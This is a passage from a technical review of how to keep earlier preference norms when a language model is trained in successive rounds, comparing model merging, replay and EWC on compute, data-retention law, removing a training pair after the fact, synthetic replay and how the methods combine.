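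Searching for the best coefficient can make merging take more compute than replay. If a developer tests 21 coefficients after each round from the second to the tenth, using 1,000 held-out pairs from every dataset so far, the search requires 1,134,000 pair evaluations. Each evaluation takes about a quarter as much compute as training on a pair, because it needs no gradient and the developer can save the reference model's scores. The search therefore takes as much compute as training on about 283,500 pairs, which brings the total for merging to the equivalent of 783,500 training pairs, compared with 590,000 for replay. With only five coefficients, the total for merging would be 567,500.

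Replay and EWC need tuning too, and each setting requires a new training run. Testing three replay shares, averaging 20%, in every round would raise replay's total to 1.67 million pairs. Merging therefore still takes the least compute of the three to tune thoroughly.

Huang and colleagues reduced the compute needed by searching for merging coefficients on a smaller model from the same family. The search on a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 6 to 12 minutes. When they applied the coefficients to the 4-billion-parameter model, two merging methods lost no accuracy and a third lost 0.8 points. However, the developer must also train the small model on every dataset before the search, and the reported times exclude that training. The four tasks included instruction following and medical diagnosis but not earlier preferences.

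Using earlier results to choose which coefficients to test next also saves time. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) came within 0.6 points of its best result after 19 evaluations. It did nearly as well with 5% of the validation examples as with all of them, although this was a single run on a small model.

### Is merging data-free?

Merging usually needs some old data to choose good settings. Of the eight methods that He and colleagues tested, only plain averaging used no additional data. Fisher-weighted averaging and two others used 1,000 examples from the original training sets, and the rest used validation data to tune their settings. For some methods, tuning took up most of the running time.

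*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) notes that the methods earlier work called data-free typically either have no coefficient or are insensitive to its value. Careful tuning improved the results of methods that do have coefficients.

A developer who keeps 1,000 old pairs to choose a coefficient could also replay some of them. A few may be enough for some behaviours, since Alssum and colleagues preserved most refusals with only 50 stored examples. The developer would need to keep the replayed pairs separate from the test pairs, because a model tends to score well on pairs it has just trained on.

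A developer can merge without any old preference pairs by using a fixed coefficient, but then has no direct way to check whether the model still follows the old preferences. Every method needs held-out examples for that check. Public preference data could substitute if it covers the same norms.

### Comparisons with equal compute

Some methods use more computing resources per training step than others, so a fair comparison may need to give them different numbers of steps. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They updated the model 20 times using 41 datasets and tested its general abilities on 22 others.

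Roth and colleagues gave every method the same compute budget for each update. They measured a method's compute by multiplying its number of operations by its peak memory use relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A method that uses 25% more memory but the same number of operations per step therefore gets 20% fewer steps.

Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most from the new data but lost the most in general ability. EWC retained general abilities well but learned very little. Fine-tuning combined with merging gave the best balance, although it learned somewhat less than ordinary fine-tuning.

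Roth and colleagues by default trained every method on a mix of about one third new data, one third data from earlier updates and one third pre-training data, so they did not test merging against replay. They also placed no limit on stored data, because they considered its cost negligible. Their budget therefore accounts for EWC's extra computation but not for merging's smaller need for old data.

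*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024), a later study on the same benchmark, compared replay and merging more directly. It combined accuracy on new data and general ability into one score. Training a separate model from the original for each update and merging them all scored 54.6%. Adding replay raised this to 58.2%, and giving more weight to recent models raised it to 58.9%. Sequential training with replay scored slightly higher, at 59.1%.

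Udandarao and colleagues got the best results with a running average. After each update, they merged the new model into the average and started the next update from the result. The choice of merging formula made little difference. The best coefficient gave the new model more weight when compute was scarce than when it was plentiful.

These results concern new image tasks and general abilities, not earlier preferences or safety behaviour.

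### Legal limits on keeping preference data

The main obstacle to keeping old preference data may be legal rather than financial. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A prompt might describe the user's illness, and a record of choices might identify the annotator who made them. The law still applies after names are replaced with codes if someone can link the codes to people.

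The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a developer keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The law sets no fixed number of years, so the developer has to justify how long it keeps the data. This is harder for full retraining, which uses every old pair in every future round, than for a small buffer that the developer reviews regularly. People can also ask for erasure in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. There are exceptions, including for some legal obligations and legal claims.

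Developers also set their own limits on how long they keep data. Under consumer terms it announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training on them and for 30 days otherwise. The five-year period also covers feedback on the model's responses. Google's 2025 privacy notice for its Gemini apps allowed it to keep chats seen by human reviewers, along with related feedback, for up to three years.

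Limits like these can leave full retraining without the data from earlier rounds. With a new round every six months, the tenth comes four and a half years after the first. Under a three-year limit, the data from the first three rounds would already have been deleted. Preference pairs from paid annotators usually fall under separate contracts, so they may have different limits.

A trained model may itself contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, said that authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

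The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully on personal data. Authorities can fine the developer or order it to erase some or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Developers who keep old checkpoints for merging or as a DPO reference should therefore assess those checkpoints as well as the model they release.

### Deleting a pair after training

Deleting a preference pair from a replay buffer, or from the datasets used by the other methods, stops its future use but does not undo its effect on the weights. To remove that effect completely, the developer has to rebuild the model without the pair.

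| Training method | Steps to rebuild the model | Pairs to process |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Repeat the latest run without the pair | 500,000 |
| Sequential training with merging or EWC | Return to the second round's model and repeat rounds 3 to 10 | 400,000 |
| Replay, 20% | Return to the second round's model and repeat rounds 3 to 10 | 480,000 |
| A separate model for each round, then a merge | Retrain the third round's model and merge again | 50,000 |

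With full retraining, the developer can often wait and drop the pair in the next scheduled round, which takes no extra compute. When a removal request can't wait, training a separate model for each round takes the least compute, because the other nine models never trained on the pair and don't need retraining. Subtracting the third round's task vector works less well after sequential training, because the later rounds started from weights that already reflected the pair.

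Repeating rounds 3 to 10 also requires the data from those rounds. A developer who deletes each dataset after use holds less personal data but can't rebuild the model this way. If an affected model wrote the responses in later datasets, those responses may also carry some of the pair's influence.

EWC's importance values raise a similar problem. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* adds them to a running total that keeps every earlier dataset's contribution in full. A developer could instead reduce the old total by 10% each round, but 39% of a dataset's contribution would remain after nine more rounds. Merging also dilutes an old model's influence without removing it.

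Personal data can still influence a model's weights without the model containing that data. One pair among 50,000 may change the importance values too little to reveal anything about anyone. The board's test is whether someone could recover the data, so a developer would need to try to extract it rather than assume that averaging has made it anonymous.

### Synthetic replay

Synthetic replay uses generated examples in place of stored ones. For preference training, a developer could proceed as follows:

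1. Write or generate prompts that cover the old norms, without copying users' messages.
2. Have the model from the previous round write two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Choose the preferred response with the old reward model or, after DPO, with the reward $s(y)$ implied by the old model's probabilities.
4. Remove pairs that contain personal details, then mix the rest into the new training data.

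Labels from the old model would reproduce its mistakes. If Bhandari and colleagues' helpfulness-trained model labelled pairs like those in its test set, about a third of its labels would disagree with human choices. This may be acceptable when the aim is to preserve the old model's behaviour, but the errors could build up over many rounds.

Hsiao and colleagues succeeded with generated replay data in question answering, not preference training. The 2024 version of *COPR* partly tests the idea on preference data by comparing DPO with SPIN, which keeps the responses people preferred but has the model write the rejected ones. Both methods replayed 5% of the old examples. SPIN's final average was 0.755 and DPO's was 0.758, though SPIN's backward transfer was slightly worse, at −0.033 compared with −0.024. This suggests that generated rejected responses can work about as well as human-ranked ones.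 However, SPIN's buffer still contained the original prompts and preferred responses, so it did not remove the need to store personal data.

Rewritten examples can still identify people. In *MeMo*, for example, a language model turns documents into new questions and answers, including questions that describe a named person or thing and ask who or what it is. The identifying facts remain in these new examples. Even pairs generated from new prompts could contain personal data if the old model memorized users' messages and repeats them.

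## When does merging keep earlier norms better or worse?

Merging keeps an earlier norm best when later rounds share that norm and the models have not diverged much. It does worse with norms that only one round taught, and it can't distinguish old norms that a developer still wants from ones that a new policy has replaced. Most of the evidence concerns general abilities or image recognition, so these patterns are better supported than any estimate of how large the effect is on preference data.

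### What a smaller merge coefficient costs

Thede and colleagues instruction-tuned three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on legal data, then merged each with its original version in several proportions. They measured each merged model's average change in general abilities and default behaviour, and how much of the legal training it kept. In every model family, giving the tuned model more weight improved legal performance but increased forgetting.

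The main tests used TIES and kept only the largest 10% of weight changes. The tests on Llama-3.1-8B also included plain interpolation, a less sparse version of TIES, and DARE. The choice of method changed the shape of the trade-off, but none of the methods removed it. Training with smaller LoRA matrices or a lower learning rate produced the same kind of trade-off.

A cautious merge gives up more when the new training achieved more. Instruction tuning improved LegalBench scores by only 1.2% for the Qwen model and 1.5% for Gemma, so losing half the gain would make little difference. Llama improved by 9.6%, so losing half would matter more.

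Merging the Llama model after DPO followed the same pattern, but the trade-off looks worse. DPO had raised Llama's legal score by 15.4% and generally caused much less forgetting than instruction tuning, so merging risked a larger gain to reverse less forgetting.

When Thede and colleagues used instruction tuning followed by DPO, the order of the steps mattered. Merging the instruction-tuned model with the original and then running DPO recovered some legal performance while keeping some of the merge's benefit. A developer adding a new norm might copy this order, because merging before the last DPO run does not weaken the newest norm.

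All these tests used the original model as the older one, so they show how well merging restores behaviour the original already had. To keep a norm from an intermediate round, a developer needs to merge with the model from the end of that round. Merging towards the original can weaken such a norm, as may have happened in the MagMax safety test.

Thede and colleagues also removed the general examples from their legal training data, with mixed effects on forgetting. This result is weak evidence against replay, because those examples did not come from the models' own earlier training. It fits Lin and colleagues' finding that replayed text protects only some abilities.

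In theory, merging can offer quite a favourable trade-off, though real merges can do much worse. If the losses on the old and new data are both quadratic, a merge that gives the newly trained model weight $\alpha$ retains $\alpha^2$ of the damage that the new training did to the old norm, and loses $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the improvement on the new one. An equal merge would then avoid three quarters of the damage and keep three quarters of the improvement.

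### Models that have moved far apart

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, merged three 7-billion-parameter models with the models they started from. Qwen2.5-Coder had extra pre-training on code, while OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 had learned from written-out reasoning. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not preferences.

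The table shows the change in accuracy for plain interpolation, in percentage points, after a correction for lucky guesses.

| Newer model | Older model's share | Merged model compared with older model | Merged model compared with newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 80% | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| OpenThinker | 20% | −3.5 | +2.6 |
| OpenThinker | 80% | +1.2 | +7.3 |
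| OpenThinker3 | 20% | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| OpenThinker3 | 80% | −32.1 | −32.1 |

The shares follow the paper's formula, although the Qwen2.5-Coder results would make more sense with the two labels swapped.

One OpenThinker merge beat both models that went into it. The OpenThinker3 merges collapsed, often repeating words or phrases without ever reaching an answer, even though both original models had answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

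Qwen2.5-Coder's average scores changed little, but its maths score and its answers to individual questions changed more. At the 20% setting, the merged model got 9.5% of the questions wrong that Qwen2.5-Coder had got right, and got 10.0% right that it had got wrong. Its maths score fell from 58.9% to 45.0%. Harmon and colleagues argue that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. The same is true of norms. If a model becomes more honest but starts to reveal private information, the gain does not make up for the loss, whatever its average score.

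SLERP, which did well when Aakanksha and colleagues merged models trained for safety and general use, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

Harmon and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results. They merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more, and their models' weights may have drifted further apart than is usual in merging research. They did not test either explanation. The number of models alone can't explain the results, because the OpenThinker merge and Lin and colleagues' averaging after RLHF both succeeded with only two. Drift seems more likely, but it remains a hypothesis.

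If drift is the cause, a short DPO run should be safer to merge than a long supervised one, because DPO discourages large changes from its reference model and many developers train only small LoRA matrices. The risk would grow over many rounds without a merge. Before tuning the coefficient, a developer can check for the problem with little compute by testing a merge that weights both models equally. If that merge scores far below both models, the loss rises steeply between them, and coefficients near the middle are unlikely to work.

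### Shared knowledge survives and isolated knowledge fades

Closeness alone does not preserve a norm. In *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) tested what happens to knowledge that only one of the merged models has, using a small network that sorts photographs into 100 categories.

After ordinary training, they added a small coloured patch to a corner of half the training images. Each category had its own colour, so the network could learn to identify the category from the patch. They then trained it on a second dataset with a patch of black-and-white noise in the opposite corner, again with a different pattern for each category. Accuracy on images with a patch showed whether the network could still use it. In a separate run, both datasets used the coloured patch, which made it shared knowledge.

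The table gives accuracy in percent after merging the models from the end of each dataset.

| Newer model's share | Colour patch, in first dataset only | Noise patch, in second dataset only | No patch | Colour patch, in both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 98.5 |
| 40% | 85.2 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 98.8 |
| 70% | 71.1 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 99.0 |
| 90% | 66.5 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 99.1 |
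| 100% | 65.0 | 99.3 | 62.1 | 99.1 |

Merging did not harm the shared patch or general image recognition, but it sharply reduced the knowledge that only one model had. With 70% of the weight on the newer model, the merge recovered 18% of the colour-patch accuracy lost in the second round of training and kept 35% of the gain on the noise patch. The quadratic rule would predict 51% and 91%. The comparison is rough because the rule applies to loss, not accuracy, but the gap is large.

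Merging still helped protect the colour patch. With equal shares, accuracy on it was 79.7%, compared with 65.0% for the unmerged final model, but the network lost most of what it had learned about the noise patch.

Hess and colleagues also merged models trained separately on each dataset. When the models were weighted equally, accuracy on the colour patch was only 65.0%, so merging worked better on models trained in sequence, which is encouraging for sequential preference training. But Morrison and colleagues found that merging after sequential training lost more of an assistant's general ability than adding a separately trained task vector, so the better approach may depend on what the developer wants to keep.

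*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) found a similar pattern in fine-tuned language models. Merging strengthened knowledge that the models shared and usually erased the rest. The paper suggests using merging to remove social biases and memorized training data.

In preference training, merging better preserves norms that are common across rounds, whether or not the developer values them most. It may dilute an unusual mistake that annotators made in one round, but it may also weaken a legitimate rule about medical advice that appears in only one round.

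Norms that every round shares are also the easiest to keep without merging. In Hess and colleagues' experiment, the network scored 99.1% on the shared patch without merging. The overlapping UltraFeedback preferences (honesty and instruction following) also survived without any method to prevent forgetting. Merging is therefore most reliable where plain sequential training already does well, and its value for preferences depends on norms that overlap only partly. Refusing harmful requests may be one of these, because the same behaviour applies to many topics.

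### How repeated merging affects the first round

Suppose a developer merges after every round and $M_t$ is the merged model after round $t$:

$$M_t = (1-\alpha)\,M_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t$$

The first-round model $M_1$ has a share of $(1-\alpha)^{t-1}$ in the merged model after round $t$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this share halves each round, as in the earlier three-round example.

| Merge coefficient | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
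|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 0.2 | 41.0% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 38.7% | 13.5% |
| $1/t$ in round $t$ | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The first round's influence on behaviour does not have to shrink this fast. If each round starts from the merged model, then $\theta_t = M_{t-1} + \Delta_t$, where $\Delta_t$ is the change made by the new training. Substituting this into the formula gives

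$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \alpha\,\Delta_t.$$

Here merging only scales down the new change, and everything from earlier rounds stays unless the new change reverses it. If round two concerns maths tutoring and barely changes the weights behind a privacy rule, the rule should stay almost intact. The table describes the worst case, in which each round trains the model all the way to that round's optimum. The table also applies when each round starts from the original model, because later models then contain nothing from the first round.

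Results from Udandarao and colleagues fit this arithmetic. Their running average, in which each round starts from the merged model, worked best over 20 and 50 image tasks. Over 100 tasks, starting each round from the original model and merging the results worked best. Starting from the merged model taught the network more about the new tasks, but this method fell to third place because the network lost more general ability.

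One likely reason is that changes add up when each round starts from the merged model, so the weights can keep moving away from the original. When each round starts from the original, the merged change is a weighted average of the separate changes, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The experiment also reused a coefficient tuned for 20 tasks, and a smaller coefficient might have done better over 100 tasks.

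Merging also became more effective as models grew from 62 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger merged models learned about as much as models given plain sequential training, and kept more general ability.

These results are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show how much the network retained from its first task. In a one-off merge of all the models, Udandarao and colleagues got better results when they gave recent models more weight than older ones. Those models had also replayed old data, which may have made up for the small weight on older models. A developer who doesn't use replay and picks the merging coefficient with the best average score could choose one that erases what the model learned in the first round.

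### When old and new norms conflict

The discussion so far has assumed that the old norms are worth keeping. When a new norm replaces an old one, the methods also differ in how easily a developer can specify what each method should forget. The comparison below is inferred from how the methods work, not from a direct test.

Averaging two rules doesn't always produce a sensible rule. Suppose an old policy lets a medical assistant give drug doses to users who say they are nurses, and a new policy lets it do so only for users with a prescription. Suppose the model trained on each policy has log-odds of +2 for giving the dose when that policy's condition holds and −2 otherwise, and that merging the weights averages the log-odds. The table shows how often each model would give the dose.

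| User | Old model | New model | Equal merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse without a prescription | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Prescription, but not a nurse | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| Nurse with a prescription | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Neither | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The merged model keeps what the two policies share and behaves randomly where they differ. Giving the newer model 80% of the weight helps, but the assistant would still give a dose to 23% of nurses without a prescription. A compromise makes more sense for preferences that come in degrees. If one model writes 100-word answers and another writes 300-word answers, answers of about 200 words may suit everyone.

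Merging also can't restore one old behaviour without restoring others. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made Llama models much less verbose and lowered their performance across languages. A developer might welcome the shorter answers and want to recover only the multilingual performance, but merging with the original model moves both back towards where they were. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be desirable, but their stability score counts both as forgetting, so a merge that restored the long answers would count as a success.

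A developer can limit the problem by training a separate model for each round and leaving the one trained on the outdated rule out of the merge. But this also removes everything else learned in that round. The developer can also merge first and train on the new rule afterwards, so that the last run can override the old rule.

Replay gives the developer more control. Before each new round, they can search the buffer for prompts that the new policy covers, delete or relabel the outdated pairs, and keep the rest. With dark experience replay, they must also delete the stored outputs for those prompts, because training on them would reinforce the old rule even if the labels were correct.

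The search doesn't have to be perfect. If 100 outdated pairs remain alongside 1,000 new ones with the opposite preference, the DPO loss across all 1,100 pairs is lowest when the model favours the new response with 91% probability. A larger problem is a pair that conflicts with the new policy in a way the search can't detect, such as a helpful answer that mentions a dose only in passing.

EWC has no such record to edit. Its importance values add up the contributions of all the old pairs, so it protects outdated preferences as firmly as current ones. In the earlier example with two weights, EWC held norm A's main weight in place much more firmly than plain averaging did. This helps if the developer still wants norm A, but not if norm B has replaced it.

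A developer who still has the old data could remove the outdated pairs and recalculate the importance values. This would free the weights that mattered only to the old rule, but EWC would then need the old data, as replay does. CPPO avoids part of the problem because it protects old behaviour only while the newest reward model still scores it highly.

### Values from successive centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can keep up as values change. They trained Llama 3 models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for people of the time. Another model then learned from each stand-in's preferences in turn.

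The study compared continuing training from the previous century's model with restarting from the initial model each time and training only on the current century's preferences. Unlike full retraining, the second approach carried nothing over from training on earlier centuries.

The score adds up how closely the model's values match those of each stand-in, based on 19 measures of moral choices, values and worldview. The maximum is 8.

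| Training method | Continue from the previous model | Restart from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.58 | 4.28 |
| DPO | 7.03 | 6.91 |

With DPO, the two approaches did about equally well, so earlier values don't seem to have stopped the model from learning later ones. This suggests that sequential DPO alone can replace old norms. A remedy for forgetting could then do harm by preserving norms that the model would otherwise have lost.

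The RLHF results are harder to interpret because repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could not give usable answers, and Qiu and colleagues scored those rounds as zero. In another test, which rewarded closeness to the values of later centuries, RLHF scored 23.3 out of 45 when it continued from the previous model and 16.8 when it did not. The difference between the two approaches may therefore reflect unstable training more than old values.

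The high DPO scores also overstate how well the model followed each change. The 19 measures are likelihoods, which are never negative, so two very different sets of values can look similar. Qiu and colleagues add that the stand-ins could reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and they call their results exploratory.

They did not test merging, replay or EWC, but their design could be adapted to do so. If every stand-in labelled the same pairs of responses, researchers could separate the pairs that two centuries' stand-ins label the same way from the pairs they label differently. A model trained with a good method would stay accurate on the first group and switch to the newer labels on the second.

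## Do merging, replay and regularization work better together?

The three methods usually work better together, but the combined gain tends to be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In two studies, adding merging to replay raised average accuracy by about one or two points, and a third found a larger improvement. The only test on preference data used replay throughout and found a clear benefit from a step that resembles merging. Regularization contributes mainly through its importance estimates, which some methods now use to decide which weight changes to discard.

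### Replay and merging over 20 image tasks

Replaying one old example for every new one doubles the computation needed for training, so Hickok looked for ways to prevent as much forgetting with fewer old examples. Hickok pre-trained an image classifier on 600 categories, then taught it 20 tasks of six new categories each. One series of runs measured accuracy on only the new categories, and another also measured how well the model retained the original 600.

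The first change, called consolidation, moves much of the replay to the end of each task. For 1,000 new examples, standard replay would use 1,000 old ones. A consolidated run might mix in 250 old examples while the model learns the new task, then train on another 200 afterwards, drawn evenly from earlier categories. That is 45% of the usual amount, and consolidation matched or slightly beat standard replay in both series.

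The second change is to merge the models from before and after each task and start the next task from the result. Hickok compared this with training a separate model on each task and merging them all at the end. Each table cell gives percent accuracy, first with 35% of the usual number of old examples and then with 100%.

| Method | New categories (first series) | Original categories (second series) | New categories (second series) |
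|---|---|---|---|
| Standard replay | 72.0 / 73.8 | 59.3 / 59.7 | 57.9 / 58.5 |
| Consolidation | 73.1 / 76.1 | 59.5 / 60.1 | 58.3 / 59.7 |
| Merge after each task | 73.5 / 76.0 | 59.4 / 59.9 | 58.4 / 59.8 |
| Merge after each task, with consolidation | 73.8 / 76.5 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 58.8 / 60.0 |
| Separate models, merged | – | 59.4 / 59.4 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| Separate models, merged, with consolidation | 72.5 / 73.7 | 59.5 / 59.6 | 58.8 / 58.8 |

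With both merging and consolidation, the model matched standard replay while using 65% fewer old examples. Compute falls by less, because the model still trains on every new example. For 1,000 new examples, the total number of training examples falls from 2,000 to 1,350, or by about a third.

The gains from consolidation and merging seem to largely overlap. With the full amount of replay, consolidation added 2.3 points in the first series and merging added 2.2, but the two together added only 2.7. Hickok tuned every available setting for each combination, which favors methods with more settings.

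Merging was not a substitute for replay. In the first series, it added about two points whether the model replayed many old examples or few. But with one old example for every ten new ones, the merged model reached only 66.1%, compared with 73.8% for standard replay without merging.

Replay also helped when Hickok trained the models separately. Mixing pre-training images into each model's training raised the merged model's accuracy from 58.9% to 59.4% on the original categories and from 58.2% to 58.8% on the new ones. Adding images from earlier tasks brought no clear further benefit.

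These results come from image recognition, where learning a new category never requires the model to relabel an old picture. Training on a new preference dataset can require the model to reverse a preference it learned earlier, so the savings may not carry over.

### The same combination in language models

Kleiman and colleagues tested the combination on four text-classification tasks in turn, using Qwen3-1.7B. They gave each method the same total number of tokens. After the first task, the replay versions used about 10% of their tokens on old examples.

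| Method | Final average accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated merging | 78.4% | 117.5 seconds |
| Replay | 78.8% | 133.0 seconds |
| Both | 79.8% | 130.7 seconds |

The combination beat replay alone by an average of 1.0 point over three runs, using about the same amount of compute. The gain is small, but it required only one extra copy of the weights and some simple arithmetic.

*AIMMerging* found a larger gain with the older T5-large model. Its method pauses training at intervals and briefly trains a copy of the model on stored replay examples. It then takes the model from the previous merge and adds the weight changes from both the new data and the replay examples. The loss on the replay examples also helps determine when to merge.

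On a sequence of 15 tasks, this method had a final average of 77.9, compared with 70.9 for replay alone and 81.8 for joint training. Backward transfer improved from −15.4 to −1.8. The elaborate timing probably accounts for little of the improvement in the final average, since an earlier method that merged at fixed intervals scored 77.8.

Combining methods did not always help. When Kleiman and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a 14-billion-parameter model, repeated merging without replay scored 79.9%, compared with 78.9% for their version of AIMMerging and 78.6% for replay. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, AIMMerging led by 2.7 points. The value of replay may therefore depend on model size, although the advantage of merging alone was smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 14 billion.

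Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, argue that storage is cheap enough for developers to keep far more old data than most continual-learning studies allow. In their image-classification experiments, large replay buffers greatly reduced forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn. When old examples dominate the mix, the training data changes little from one stage to the next, so the model changes little too.

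A merge that pulls the weights back towards an older model could make this worse. Cho and colleagues instead keep a running average of the weights during training and reset the weights that contribute least to learning the new task. They report better accuracy than more complex methods while using about as much compute as plain replay. A developer with a large buffer should therefore check how well the model learns each new norm before adding another safeguard for the old ones.

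### A merging-like step on preference data

LifeAlign provides the closest evidence on earlier preferences. Its replay buffer and modified DPO loss work during training, and a further step, also called consolidation, adjusts the weight change afterwards. Unlike Hickok's consolidation, this step involves no extra training. After each preference dataset, Li and colleagues do the following for each LoRA matrix:

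1. **Filter the update.** They split the change into components ordered by size and keep the fewest that hold at least 90% of the total squared size. If the components have sizes 3, 1 and 0.5, the first holds 88% and the first two hold 98%, so they keep two.
2. **Damp the overlap.** They find the part of the filtered change that lies in directions used by earlier updates and multiply it by 0.5.
3. **Add the rest.** They add the damped part and all of the remaining change to the weights from before this dataset.

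If $U_{\text{overlap}}$ is the part that shares directions with earlier updates and $U_{\text{new}}$ is the remainder, the result is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + U_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,U_{\text{overlap}}.$$

An ordinary merge with the previous model multiplies the whole change by the merge coefficient $\alpha$. LifeAlign in effect uses a coefficient of 1 for new directions and 0.5 for old ones, so it can protect earlier learning without shrinking the whole change.

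Suppose an earlier update was $(1, 0)$ and the new one is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The new update's first number partly reverses the earlier update. LifeAlign halves that number and adds $(-0.3, 0.8)$. But it would also reduce $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.3, 0.8)$, although that update reinforces the earlier one. The reduction doesn't depend on whether the two updates agree, even though Li and colleagues describe the overlap as conflict.

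They tested the consolidation step and the modified DPO loss separately on their six preference datasets.

| Version | Backward transfer, judge only | Final average, judge only | Backward transfer, all scores | Final average, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | −7.02 | 49.11 | −4.98 | 31.63 |
| Modified loss only | −4.47 | 51.83 | −2.49 | 34.50 |
| Consolidation only | −0.01 | 55.63 | −0.41 | 36.21 |
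| Both | +1.31 | 57.42 | +0.91 | 37.66 |

Consolidation removed almost all of the average forgetting measured by the judge and raised the final score by 6.5 points. The higher final score matters because a method can also reduce forgetting by learning less. The modified loss had a much smaller benefit.

All four versions appear to have used replay. Li and colleagues do not say so explicitly, but the version with neither part had a final BLEU-4 score of 21.3, close to the 22.7 for their replay baseline and far above the 11.5 for no remedy. The experiment therefore supports adding a merging-like consolidation step to replay. It does not show whether the step would work without replay, and Li and colleagues leave a replay-free version of LifeAlign to future work.

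Replay could be essential to the result. When the training mix includes old pairs, the weight change already balances old and new preferences, and consolidation only has to refine it. Without old pairs, the change might undo much more of the earlier training, and halving part of it might not be enough. Plain averaging could also perform differently, since it scales every direction equally.

The step has a drawback when a new norm replaces an old one. The correction may lie largely in the directions of the earlier update, and LifeAlign halves that part. LifeAlign's consolidation step also adds every update to the same weights and has no rule for choosing between norms, although Chen and colleagues see the method as pointing towards models that retrieve old preferences only where they apply. The developer might therefore need to turn off the damping for the round that trains the new norm.

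### Learning the update on an earlier checkpoint

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, combine merging with an importance estimate like the one in EWC. Their method, grafting, starts from an earlier version of the model, called the donor. They fine-tune the donor on the new data, calculate how its weights changed, and add a scaled version of that change to the current model:

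$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{current}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{M}\left(\theta_{\text{donor, tuned}} - \theta_{\text{donor}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{M}$ is an optional mask that removes the riskiest parts of the change. The simplest mask gives each weight a score of $F_i\Delta_i^2$, where $F_i$ is its Fisher information on old tasks and $\Delta_i$ is its proposed change, and sets the highest-scoring changes to zero. EWC uses a similar quantity as a penalty during training, whereas grafting applies it once, after training.

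To explain the use of a donor, Wu and colleagues describe a simplified model with one part for an old task and one for a new task. If the model sends a share $\varepsilon$ of the new task's input through the old part, the ratio of the old part's training signal to the new part's is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. If later training on the old task raises that share from 5% to 20%, the ratio rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, so learning the new task disturbs the old part more. An earlier checkpoint avoids some of this interference.

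They tested the idea on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They trained the checkpoint from before these stages, and the one from after each stage, on hard maths problems. Of these four, the earliest checkpoint gave the best results, followed by the supervised checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint and the finished model. Each stage therefore seems to have made the model harder to fine-tune. Some checkpoints from before the end of pre-training worked even better.

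If repeated preference training has the same effect, later rounds would be harder to learn, and starting each one from the latest model would be a disadvantage. However, the experiment included only one DPO stage and measured only maths. A very early checkpoint could also be a poor donor for preference data, because many preference pairs are meant for a model that can already hold a conversation.

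Other evidence on where to start is mixed. Morrison and colleagues' results conflict with those of Hess and colleagues, and Hickok's separately trained models fell further behind sequentially trained ones as the number of tasks grew. Wu and colleagues added only one new task at a time, so they did not test whether grafts interfere over many rounds.

### How well grafting retained old abilities

In the clearest test of forgetting, Wu and colleagues wrote 1,125 facts about 200 fictional entities and phrased each one as a question in eight ways. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the questions and tested it on new phrasings. They measured retention with three sets of competition maths problems.

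After grafting with a mask, the model correctly answered 99.5% of the questions about new facts and 39.0% of the maths problems, at or above the original model's maths score. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned the facts equally well but lost some maths ability. The best mask used a Fisher estimate that accounts for some interactions between weights in the same layer, and it removed 0.1% of the directions in the weight change. A mask based on a diagonal estimate had to remove 1% to do as well.

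With Fisher-weighted averaging, the model learned none of the new facts. The old tasks' importance values were usually much larger than the new tasks', so the average kept nearly all the old weights. *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023) proposed this kind of averaging after each task to reduce forgetting. The result adds to He and colleagues' finding that Fisher weighting did not improve on a plain average of language models.

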